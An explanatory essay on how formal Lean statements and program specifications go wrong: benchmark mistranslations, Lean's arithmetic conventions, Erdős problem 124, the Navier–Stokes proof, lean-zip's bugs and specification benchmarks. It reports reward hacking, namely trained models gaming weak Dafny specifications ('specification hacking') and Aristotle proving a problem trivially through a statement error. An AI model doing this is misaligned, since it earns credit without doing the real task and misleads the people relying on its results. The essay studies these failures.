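Another contest problem gives 997 points in the plane and asks for a proof that the midpoints between them include at least 1,991 different points. The first formal version in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all lie in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the statement was too strong to be true. It also weakened the problem by counting each point as the midpoint between itself and itself, which made 1,991 easier to reach. A later version corrected both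 errors.

A third problem is about an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. CombiBench expressed "shortest" by requiring that no natural number below N is a period. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word. No word can meet the requirement, so the theorem was vacuous and a model could prove it without considering words. Requiring only that no *positive* number below N is a period fixes the statement.

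A formal statement can also be about a different object from the one intended. For example, the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5. But unless the statement specifies otherwise, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers, whose division drops the remainder. Then 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, so the smallest n is 9.

A formal statement that leaves out part of the conclusion is weaker than the original, but one that leaves out a hypothesis is stronger, because it has to cover more cases. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically make a problem easier, which is true of a missing part of the conclusion, but their main example is missing a hypothesis. A textbook exercise about a linear map T from a space V to a space W asks for a subspace U of V that contains no nonzero vector sent to 0 by T, and on which T still takes all its values. The exercise assumes that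 V has finite dimension, and the Lean version doesn't. The Lean version is still true, and more general, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues regard the omission as fatal. To prove it, let U be a complement of the subspace of vectors that T sends to 0, which exists by the axiom of choice. Every v in V is then u + w, with u in U and T(w) = 0, so T(v) = T(u).

Omitting a condition weakens a statement when the condition restricts something the prover has to find. Another exercise asks for a proof that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup (a subgroup whose size is the largest power of p dividing 312) for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version lets p be any number. With p = 1, the subgroup contains only the identity element and is always normal, so the statement is trivially true.

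### Subtraction and division in Lean

On paper, no number satisfies n − 1 = n. In Lean, this is a theorem:

```
theorem pred_fixed : ∃ n : Nat, n - 1 = n := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

The proof supplies 0, and `rfl` makes the kernel calculate 0 − 1 and confirm that the result is 0. Every Lean function has to return a value of the right type for every input. There is no −1 among the natural numbers, so the developers chose 0 as the result whenever ordinary subtraction would go below zero. This doesn't make Lean inconsistent, because the minus sign between natural numbers stands for a function that agrees with ordinary subtraction only when the result isn't negative. The theorem becomes false if one replaces `Nat` with the integers (`Int`) or adds the condition 0 < n.

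Lean treats division the same way, defining anything divided by 0 as 0. The equation 1/x = 0 therefore has the solution x = 0 in Lean, although it has no real solution in ordinary mathematics. The convention can also make a true claim false. For example, "if x/y = 0, then x = 0" fails in Lean for x = 1 and y = 0, so the theorem needs the hypothesis that y is not 0.

The effect is easy to miss in a longer statement. One problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, defines M as the numbers a² + 1 and N as the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. With ordinary subtraction, M is {2, 5, 10, ...} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, ...}, so M is part of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so when b is 1, 2 or 3, b² − 4b comes out as 0 instead of a negative number, and b² − 4b + 5 is 5. N is then {5, 10, 17, ...}, which doesn't contain 2, so the claim that M is part of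 N is false, and N is part of M instead.

A missing condition can combine with a convention of this kind to make a theorem vacuous. Another FormalMath problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The Lean version omits "positive". Mathlib treats the list of divisors of 0 as empty, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies 0 = 1, and no sequence can satisfy it.

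Specialists also misremember these conventions. Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value, so the logarithm of −2 equals that of 2. Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead write that Mathlib gives every negative number the logarithm 0.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who presented their audit at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, wrote programs that search formal statements for common faults. For example, when a statement subtracts b from a in the natural numbers, one program tries to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses and warns if it can't. Others look for a counterexample among small values or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. If they succeed, Lean can check the result and so certify the defect.

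They ran these programs on 13 variants of five benchmarks (miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench), with 10,318 entries in total, counting duplicates. The programs produced 4,833 warnings and 398 certified defects. Half of the certified defects, 199, are uses of axioms in ProverBench, DeepSeek's benchmark of 325 problems. An axiom in a problem file is a fault because a model can cite it instead of proving anything, but it doesn't show that anybody mistranslated the problem. The example in the audit is the axiom that −a/(1 + a) > −1 whenever a > −1, which is true and easy to prove.

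Dividing these totals by the number of entries gives 47 per cent for warnings and 4 per cent for certified defects, but neither figure is an error rate. Two of the miniF2F variants contain the same statements, so each of their 74 warnings is counted twice. One statement can trigger several warnings, and some warnings are false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 42 to be real issues. The certified defects leave out many mismatches, because the programs check only the Lean code and can't detect when a true and sensible statement covers only half of the original problem.

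Defects in formal statements can lower or raise a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified defects and ran two models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but after the corrections DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and provers scored lower on a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired such statements.

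Unprovable statements lower a benchmark score and trivial ones raise it, so the two effects can cancel. Suppose a model would solve half of a 100-problem benchmark if every statement were formalized correctly. If ten statements are unprovable and another ten are trivial, the model loses about five solutions and gains about five. It still scores about 50, although a fifth of the problems are defective.

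Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare Lean statements with the original problems, checking 92 problems for six types of error each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87 per cent of the errors, but 70 per cent of the errors it reported were false. GPT-5.2 found 91 per cent, and 76 per cent of its reports were false. Most of the problems came from collections with known errors, so the share of false reports would probably be even larger in a benchmark with fewer errors. Newer models may do better, but at these rates a model can help people decide which statements to read first and can't be relied on to approve them.

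Automatic translation into Lean can be much less accurate than these benchmarks suggest. In a self-published evaluation, *From 67% to 97%*, igorrivin (2026) gave Harmonic's Aristotle 823 problems from a classic textbook by Pólya and Szegő to translate into Lean and prove. Aristotle produced complete proofs for 97.6 per cent, but igorrivin judged only 67.3 per cent of the translations correct. So for at least 30 per cent of the problems, Lean had accepted a proof of the wrong theorem. AlphaProof could tolerate such errors in its training problems, but here each proof was supposed to answer a particular question in the book.

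### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open problems scattered through his papers. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website he originally made for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). On 30 November 2025, Anh Nguyễn reported in a Lean forum thread that Aristotle had proved problem 124 in Lean "all by itself" (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025).

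The problem starts with several different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

In the version that Aristotle solved, d⁰ = 1 counts as a power of d. For 3, 4 and 7, the available powers are then 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. A short argument settles this version:

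1. Go through the powers in increasing order, and let x be the next one. For each base d, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
2. The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so all the powers before x add up to at least x − 1.
3. Suppose the powers before x can make every number up to their total. Adding x to each of those sums makes every number from x up to the new total. By step 2 there is no gap between the old numbers and the new ones.

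Continuing this way reaches every positive whole number.

Erdős asked a harder version in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li. In that version the powers start at d¹ or higher, so there are no 1s. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the list starts 3, 4, 7, 9, which can't make 1, 2, 5 or 6. The argument above fails at the first step, and the question is whether the gaps eventually stop. The bases must also have no common divisor greater than 1, because if they were all multiples of 3, for example, every sum would be too.

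Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, replied to Nguyễn within an hour that, before anyone got excited, someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the Lean statement was right. Buzzard also remarked on how short the solution was. About three hours after Nguyễn's first message, Bloom explained in the thread that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős had posed, but that it was the easier of two versions. Bloom put its difficulty at the level of a mathematics competition.

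In the meantime, people had described the problem as open for 30 years. Bloom replied that this doesn't mean anyone had seriously tried to solve it, and reported not having done so. The mathematician John Baez reported that Harmonic's website later claimed Aristotle had solved several Erdős problems "which had been unsolved for decades". Baez adds that for another of Aristotle's Erdős problems, number 480, it found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the statement had m ≠ 0 where it should have had n ≠ 0.

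They also classify problem 124 as a mistranslation, but Bloom's account suggests otherwise. The easier version appears in two little-known problem collections from 1997, so the Lean statement matches something Erdős wrote. Bloom speculates that Erdős had the harder version in mind and wrote it down wrongly, though Erdős died in 1996 and cannot confirm this. If Bloom is right, the mismatch existed before anyone used Lean, and comparing the Lean code with the 1997 text would not have revealed it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page from the company's collection of conjectures in Lean, now has a separate theorem for each version and credits the solution of the easier one to Boris Alexeev, who used Aristotle.

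Even a faithful statement may not be worth much attention. In Rute's forum thread, Joseph Myers discussed a set of AI-written solutions, of which human graders had judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Myers thought formalizing the solutions would help separate the two groups but would do much less to settle whether the results were interesting.

### What each defence leaves to people

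Comparator and SafeVerify lock the theorem statement so that a generator can't replace it with an easier one. They can't help if the statement was already wrong when it was locked, as with problem 124, where nobody had tampered with the statement.

An expert can find such errors by reading the statement, but needs to know both Lean and the subject. Bloom recognized the easier version because he knew where Erdős had published each one. A Lean expert without that knowledge would have found nothing wrong. A mathematician who doesn't know Lean could miss that `n - 1` equals 0 when the natural number `n` is 0. Even someone who knows both could easily miss a mistyped variable name, which Lean may silently treat as a new variable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning off the setting that allows this.

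Back-translation means asking a person or a model who hasn't seen the original problem to put the Lean statement into ordinary language. Comparing the result with the original can reveal a missing condition or an omitted part of the question. But the translation can easily miss Lean's conventions. A natural translation of `∃ n : Nat, n - 1 = n` is "there is a natural number n with n − 1 = n", which is accurate word for word but doesn't show that the statement is true in Lean, where 0 − 1 is 0 for natural numbers. Someone also has to judge whether the two informal versions mean the same thing.

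One can test a definition by proving simple facts about it. If `IsSorted` is right, one should be able to prove that the list 1, 2, 3 is sorted and that 2, 1 is not. For a theorem with complicated hypotheses, the most useful test is to prove that at least one object satisfies them all. Trying this for the repeating word would have exposed the contradiction. People still have to choose the tests, and a wrong definition can pass any finite number of them. If Mathlib has a widely used definition of the same concept, proving that the new definition is equivalent to it is better.

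Developers can also have a prover try to disprove the statement. This works well for statements that are too strong, such as the one about the 997 points, although a person then has to determine whether the translation or the original claim is wrong. It doesn't work for statements that are too weak, because these are often true, as the easier version of problem 124 is. To detect a vacuous theorem, the prover has to look for a contradiction among the hypotheses instead.

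Finally, two people can formalize the same problem separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. The kernel can check this proof, since both versions are formal. But once both theorems have proofs, proving them equivalent is trivial, because any two true statements imply each other. The comparison is informative only if it comes before the proofs, or if it covers the definitions inside the statements, for example by showing that both versions of "sorted" apply to the same lists. Both people may also misread an ambiguous problem in the same way, which is more likely if they use the same language model.

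### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that an internal system had proved that such a flow can break down, and released a paper and a Lean proof.

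According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the project began on 28 August, the system found the solution after 88 hours, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that a second AI model did the formalization.

The Clay Institute's description of the problem contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would settle it. A proof of A or B would show that a flow with no external force always stays smooth, in unbounded space for A and in periodically repeating space for B. A proof of C or D would show that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force, no smooth solution lasts for all time. Mint reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. If the Lean statement matches them, the certificate applies to fluids under a suitably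 chosen external force. It doesn't by itself show that a fluid with no external force can break down, though a reader of the headlines might assume it does.

The Lean statement also has to define what counts as a solution, and Mathlib's conventions can affect what that definition allows. Mathlib sets a function's derivative to 0 at any point where it has none, and sets its integral to 0 if it has no finite integral. Statement C considers only solutions with bounded energy, and the energy is an integral. If the Lean definition required only that this integral stay below some bound, flows with infinite energy would qualify too, because Mathlib would set their integral to 0.

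Such a slip would be harmless here. The theorem is that no solution exists, so a looser definition of "solution" makes it stronger. A definition that is too strict would be dangerous, because if nothing could satisfy it, the theorem would be true for every starting flow and trivial to prove. The conditions on the starting flow and the force carry the opposite risk. The theorem requires only that a suitable flow and force exist, and looser conditions make them easier to find. A reviewer should therefore check whether the conditions on the solution are too strict and whether those on the starting flow and the force are too loose.

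Two test facts would give some protection against a wrong definition. A fluid at rest with no force should count as a solution, which rules out a definition that nothing can satisfy. In the periodic case, the equations with no external force are also solved by a flow with zero pressure and velocity e^(−4π²νt) · sin(2πy) in the x direction, where ν is the viscosity. A definition with the wrong sign for viscosity would fail this second test.

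The best defence would be an independent formalization. Someone with no connection to OpenAI could write statement C in Lean from the Clay Institute's text, without looking at OpenAI's version, and then prove that OpenAI's theorem implies it. Comparator could check the combined proof against the independent statement. A mistake in OpenAI's definitions would then not matter, since people would rely on the independent statement instead. The related work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge can't provide this check because, according to International Business Times, it concerns different equations, those for fluids without viscosity.

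Mathematicians have so far said more about the paper than about the Lean statement. According to International Business Times, nobody had independently verified the result when OpenAI announced it, and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found the 166-page paper very hard to learn from. Their belief is evidence for the theorem, but the Lean statement could contain a mistake even if the paper is correct.

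Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the day after the announcement, observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a readable explanation. Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean verification wasn't finished. This makes the formal statement more important, since it may be the only part of a new result that outsiders can read. In the comments, one reader thought an incorrectly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, and presumed that somebody had carefully checked the Navier–Stokes statement by then.

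That may well be right. The Clay Institute's text is precise and many experts know it, so a mismatch should be easier to find than in problem 124. But it is still unconfirmed who has compared the Lean definitions with that text, or whether anyone outside OpenAI has formalized the problem separately. NPR reports that OpenAI has set up an independent advisory group, which includes the mathematician Martin Hairer, to help review and publicize new results. The group could publish a line-by-line comparison of the Lean statement with statements C and D, signed by the people who made it.

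## What a proof about a program leaves unproved

Reviewers can compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem with a problem statement that the Clay Institute published long before anyone solved the problem. Software rarely comes with such a statement. A user asks for a program in a sentence or two, and an agent may write everything else. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides the agent's work into the program, the *specification* and the proof. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do for every valid input, and the proof shows that the program does it. As with any formal statement, the kernel can't check whether the specification is what the user wanted.

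*Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes ten agents that built a small programming language in Lean in one weekend. They wrote about 7,400 lines, including 52 theorems with complete proofs, and de Moura wrote none of the code. Somebody still has to read the theorems to check whether they are the ones a user of the language needs. If the same model writes the specification and the program, it can misread the request the same way both times, and the proof will still succeed. The theorems are also about functions in Lean's logic, not the compiled program that the user runs.

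### A sorting function that returns an empty list

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts numbers, and the agent's specification requires only that the output is in order. This program meets it:

```
def lazySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_sorted (l : List Nat) :
    (lazySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The condition `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no element is larger than a later one. An empty list meets this condition because it has no elements, so the kernel is correct to accept the proof even though the specification is too weak.

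One could also require the output to contain the same elements as the input. This excludes `lazySort`, but not a program that drops duplicates and turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Each element must also appear the same number of times:

```
∀ x, (mySort l).count x = l.count x
```

For natural numbers, the two conditions determine the output completely, because a collection of numbers has only one sorted order. But when customer records are sorted by age, two customers of the same age can come in either order, so a user who wants them to stay in their original order needs a further condition.

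Even the complete specification for sorting numbers allows a uselessly slow program, such as one that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds an ordered one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion per second. No extra condition on the output can exclude this program, because Lean treats two functions as equal if they give the same output for every input, so every theorem about a fast sorting function also holds for the slow one. To prove anything about speed, one has to write a version of the program that counts its steps and reason about the count. Proofs about memory use need a similar approach.

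These omissions matter in practice. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor in Lean, with proofs written by language models, that runs ten times slower than the standard tool. De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives the example of a cryptographic library whose running time must not depend on the secret key, because an attacker could measure the time to learn about the key. De Moura points out that proving this requires a specialized language for reasoning about timing and memory.

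Training can lead models to exploit weak specifications even if nobody is looking for them. Tan trained open models to write verified programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier relies on automatic solvers. In the first experiments, the verified reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. Tan calls this *specification hacking*. Unlike the `apply?` fault, which was a failure of the acceptance test, it produced programs that could meet their specifications and still be useless. After Tan removed the weak tasks and let the models revise their work, training raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

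### The bugs in lean-zip

The best-documented example of a gap in verified software is lean-zip, a compression library in Lean. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C library, into Lean. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) counts about 660 Claude Code sessions and 653 merged changes between 19 February and 22 April 2026. The agent first wrote a readable Lean version and ran zlib's existing tests on it. It then stated and proved the main properties as theorems. The most important one, in simplified form, is

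```
decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

for all data smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level. The size limit came from the way the agent had built the proof. By June, according to Lean, the theorem had an explicit maximum output size instead.

This theorem covers far more cases than any test suite could. But two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so it doesn't show that the compressed data is smaller or that other programs can read it. Other theorems or tests have to establish those properties. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and people often open archives from strangers.

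In a talk on 30 March, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented the result more broadly than the theorem justified, with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author used a Claude agent to attack the library. The author first removed all the theorems, specifications and documentation, so that evidence of verification wouldn't lead the agent to stop early. The author also removed an optional connection to the original C library.

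The agent then used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to make it fail. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, and added 48 hand-written files based on known weaknesses in zlib. Other tools watched for memory errors. After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found two bugs:

- *A denial of service in the archive reader.* A ZIP file states how large its contents are. lean-zip believed this figure and tried to reserve that much memory, so a tiny file with an absurd figure could crash the program. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the figure with the size of the file first. Nobody had proved any theorems about lean-zip's archive reader.
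- *A memory error in Lean's runtime.* When a program asked for an extremely large array, the runtime's calculation of the required space overflowed and gave a small number. The runtime then reserved a tiny block of memory and could write past its end. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to the build of 11 April 2026, and any Lean program that used such arrays could be exposed to it.

The agent found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from lean-zip. This is weak evidence for the value of the correctness proofs, although the author considers it the remarkable result. Lean prevents most memory errors in ordinary code even without proofs. The main theorem is about whether the right data comes back, which fuzzers that look for crashes hardly test.

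Some readers found the post's title misleading, because it suggests that Lean accepted a false proof, when both bugs were in code that the proofs did not cover. Others replied that people run whole programs, and that a crash is just as bad for the user when the fault is in the runtime. The critics are right about the proof, since the theorem is still true and never covered the archive reader, but the title is a fair answer to the slogan in de Moura's talk. The post adds to the confusion by calling the stripped code "purely the verified code", although it later explains that the archive reader had no theorems.

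### From the theorem to the machine

For anyone who runs a verified program, the trusted base grows by several components:

| Component | What the user assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | The compiled code does what the Lean definition says | A replacement function disagrees with its definition, as in the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |
| Runtime | It manages memory correctly | The array error that the lean-zip test exposed |
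| Foreign code | Functions in other languages behave as their Lean descriptions claim | A user of lean-zip's connection to the C library runs C code that no Lean theorem covers |
| Operating system and hardware | They carry out instructions and store data correctly | A faulty memory chip changes a number |
| Environment | Files, users and other programs behave as the specification assumes | An archive states a false size |

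*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the same problem as a series of gaps between the property people want, the specification, the implementation and physical reality. A Lean proof closes only the gap between the specification and the program's definition in Lean.

Developers can shorten the list by proving more. Amazon Web Services has built LNSym, a formal model in Lean of a common type of processor. With such a model, one can try to prove that a piece of machine code gives the same results as a Lean function, which would remove the compiler from the trusted base for that function. ImperialViolet describes an attempt to do this with the help of language models. It worked for tiny functions, but neither the programmer nor the models could extend it to larger ones.

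The seL4 project is a good example of how to state what a proof leaves unproved. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and its developers proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. When they published the first proof in 2009, they said it assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. They later checked the compiled code against the C source for some processors, so on those the proof no longer relies on the compiler being correct. The project also publishes a list of its remaining assumptions. A similar list for lean-zip would have let its users see at once that nobody had verified the archive reader.

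ImperialViolet reports that the seL4 developers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. Language models can now do much of this work, but they don't make the remaining assumptions any safer.

### How benchmarks judge specifications

Benchmarks for verified code differ in how much the model has to write. *P$^{3}$* (2026) compares several of them. In Verina and CLEVER, the model writes the specification, the program and the proof. The Vericoding benchmark, AlgoVeri and Lean4Commit0 (a new benchmark based on real software libraries) supply the specification, and the model writes the program and the proof. In others, the model writes only the proof. A high score on a benchmark that supplies the specification therefore doesn't show that the model can write one.

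Specifications are also the hardest part to grade. *VERINA* (2025) tests them on examples. Suppose a function looks up position k in a list of five elements, numbered 0 to 4. A specification that allows only k < 4 is too strict because it rejects the valid position 4, and one that allows k < 6 is too loose because it accepts position 5. Such tests are easy to run, but they can miss errors that no example reveals.

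CLEVER, a set of 161 problems, is stricter because the model has to prove that its specification is equivalent to a human-written reference. If the reference is wrong, an equivalent specification is wrong too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three agents on the whole benchmark and found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

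In 15 of the problems, the reference had "P and Q" where it needed "if P, then Q". For example, a specification might require every number i to be a position in the list *and* the element there to be positive. No list satisfies this, because some numbers are always past its end. CLEVER's test can even accept a second specification with the same fault, because two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. In 13 other cases the reference was sound, but the problem's description allowed another reading, so a model could lose credit for a reasonable specification.

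De Moura argues that trying to prove a program correct exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof gets stuck. The audit supports this only in part. Claude's agent proved 104 programs correct against their reference specifications, 34 of which were flawed. GPT-5.4's agent proved 105 programs correct, 33 of them against flawed references. The agents noticed about half of the flawed references while attempting proofs, but completed proofs against most of the others.

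The agents also wrote programs for their own specifications. In one run, GPT-5.4's agent proved 142 programs correct, but only 128 of the specifications behind them counted as valid readings of the problem. Kimi K2.5's agent proved 119 programs correct, with 95 valid specifications. Some of the remaining specifications may be right, since the agents did not always reach a verdict. The counts of valid specifications also depend largely on the agents' own judgment, although Sosso and colleagues inspected the results for Claude, the strongest of the three.

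These are the main results, with the score for each step where one is available:

| Test | Specification | Program and proof | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, original evaluation | 3 of 161 | 14 of 161 | 1 of 161 |
| CLEVER, best results in Sosso and colleagues | 67 of 161 | 105 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
| Vericoding, 423 Lean tasks, GPT-5.4 in Yao | Supplied | 95.0% | Not tested |
| The 189 Verina tasks among these | Supplied | 96.3% | Not tested |
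| VeriContest, GPT-5.5 on the first attempt | 48.31% | Program 92.18%, proof 13.95% | 5.29% |

When the Vericoding benchmark was released, the reported success rate for Lean was 27 per cent. Yao now considers the benchmark effectively saturated. Yao's results also show how much the number of attempts matters, since GPT-5.4 had solved only 60.3 per cent of the tasks after the first ten of its fifty model calls.

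### The VeriContest proofs in Lean

VeriContest, from May 2026, contains programming-contest problems with solutions in Rust. Experts reviewed its specifications, and most problems have both correct test cases and altered ones that a good specification must reject. GPT-5.5's scores in the table suggest that proofs were the main obstacle.

That obstacle has largely gone. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026), Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems in about 35 hours, at a cost of $1,792. The proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms, and the agents could not change the programs or the theorems. The researchers' company, Asymptotic, makes the verifier.

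The improvement from 13.95 per cent isn't a fair measure of the difference between the two models, or between Lean and Verus, the verifier that VeriContest uses. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof, while the agents could submit up to 40 and run Lean any number of times between submissions. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 up to ten attempts in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it solved 49.

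The benchmark supplied the specifications, but a conversion program rewrote them for the new verifier in 768 problems, and agents did so in the other 239. Serbanuta and colleagues validated 658 of the new versions with the benchmark's tests. For 178 of the others, they reviewed a sample of 40, so 138 specifications seem to have had neither a complete test nor an individual review. They found no errors in the sample, which is reassuring, but it included only 20 of the 134 specifications that couldn't be tested because they make claims about too many values to check. Finding no errors in those 20 doesn't rule out an error rate of 10 per cent among the 134.

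The theorems are about Lean translations of the Rust programs, so the translation software is part of the trusted base for anyone who wants to run the Rust programs. Serbanuta and colleagues ran translated programs on 19,555 test cases and got the same output as the originals every time. These cases come from 105 problems, about a tenth of the benchmark.

### Whether review moves from code to specifications

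De Moura thinks machine-written proofs make it safe to accept code from an untrusted source. A specification defines what counts as correct independently of the model, so the proof will fail if the code has a hidden flaw that violates it. In his view, writing the specification becomes the core of engineering. He concedes that this isn't always easy, but considers it easier than writing an optimized program.

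Others accept that the proofs work but think that people will have just as much to review. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, suggests that the verifier check the answer and a human check the question, and doubts that people can delegate the choice of what to ask. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* objects to the assumption that formal work must be good. De Moura writes that "A proof cannot be gamed", which is true if the specification is complete, but Tan's models could game the specification instead.

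The disagreement is partly about how long specifications are, which varies a lot. lean-zip is a large library, but its main theorem fits in a few lines. The specification can be this short because decompression should just undo compression. Many programs have no such simple relation between their parts.

ImperialViolet's decompressor is a more typical example. One of its functions builds a table for decoding compressed data. The specification has four conditions: the table has the right size, each symbol has the right number of entries, every entry leads to a valid place in the table, and for each symbol exactly one entry leads to any given place. Several language models could prove this in about 20 minutes. The conditions are readable to someone who understands the compression format, but the author had to read the relevant part of the format's description half a dozen times. Reading a specification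 can therefore take less time than reading the code but still require the same expertise.

A specification can be longer than the program it describes. One VeriContest problem asks for the digits of a whole number in reverse, or 0 if the result is too large for a 32-bit integer. In the shortened version that Serbanuta and colleagues print, the specification is longer than the program. Both build the answer digit by digit, though the specification uses numbers of unlimited size and so doesn't have to deal with overflow. Specifying instead that reversing twice gives back the original number would be shorter but wrong, because 120 becomes 21 and then 12.

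To avoid long specifications, de Moura proposes using a simple, slow program as the specification for a fast one. For sorting, the simple program could repeatedly remove the smallest number from the list and add it to the output. A reader can check this program in a minute, and the agent can then write a faster one using any method and prove that the two always give the same output. This works well when the specification program is simple, but for the digit problem it is about as complicated as the code it specifies.

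Specifications also change. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a mathematician who repairs a proof keeps the same theorem, while many changes to software also change its specification. People can review a theorem's statement once, but they have to review a program's specification again whenever the intended behaviour changes.

De Moura also claims that verified components are guaranteed to work correctly together if their proofs use a shared specification. A commenter in regulator's forum thread on *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* calls this a mistake. The claim holds for properties that the shared specification covers, but components that each meet their own guarantees can still fail together. Suppose component A always replies after it receives a message from B, and B always replies after it receives one from A. Both can have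 correct proofs, yet if each waits for the other to begin, the system never does anything. Ruling this out requires specifying and proving that the whole system makes progress.

Accepting unread code is easiest to justify when an agent speeds up an existing program without changing its specification. People have already reviewed that specification, and the proof covers every input, so they don't have to read the new code to know that its results are right. They can measure its speed and memory use separately. When an agent adds a new feature, somebody has to decide what the feature should do and read the new specification carefully, even if the agent supplies a proof.
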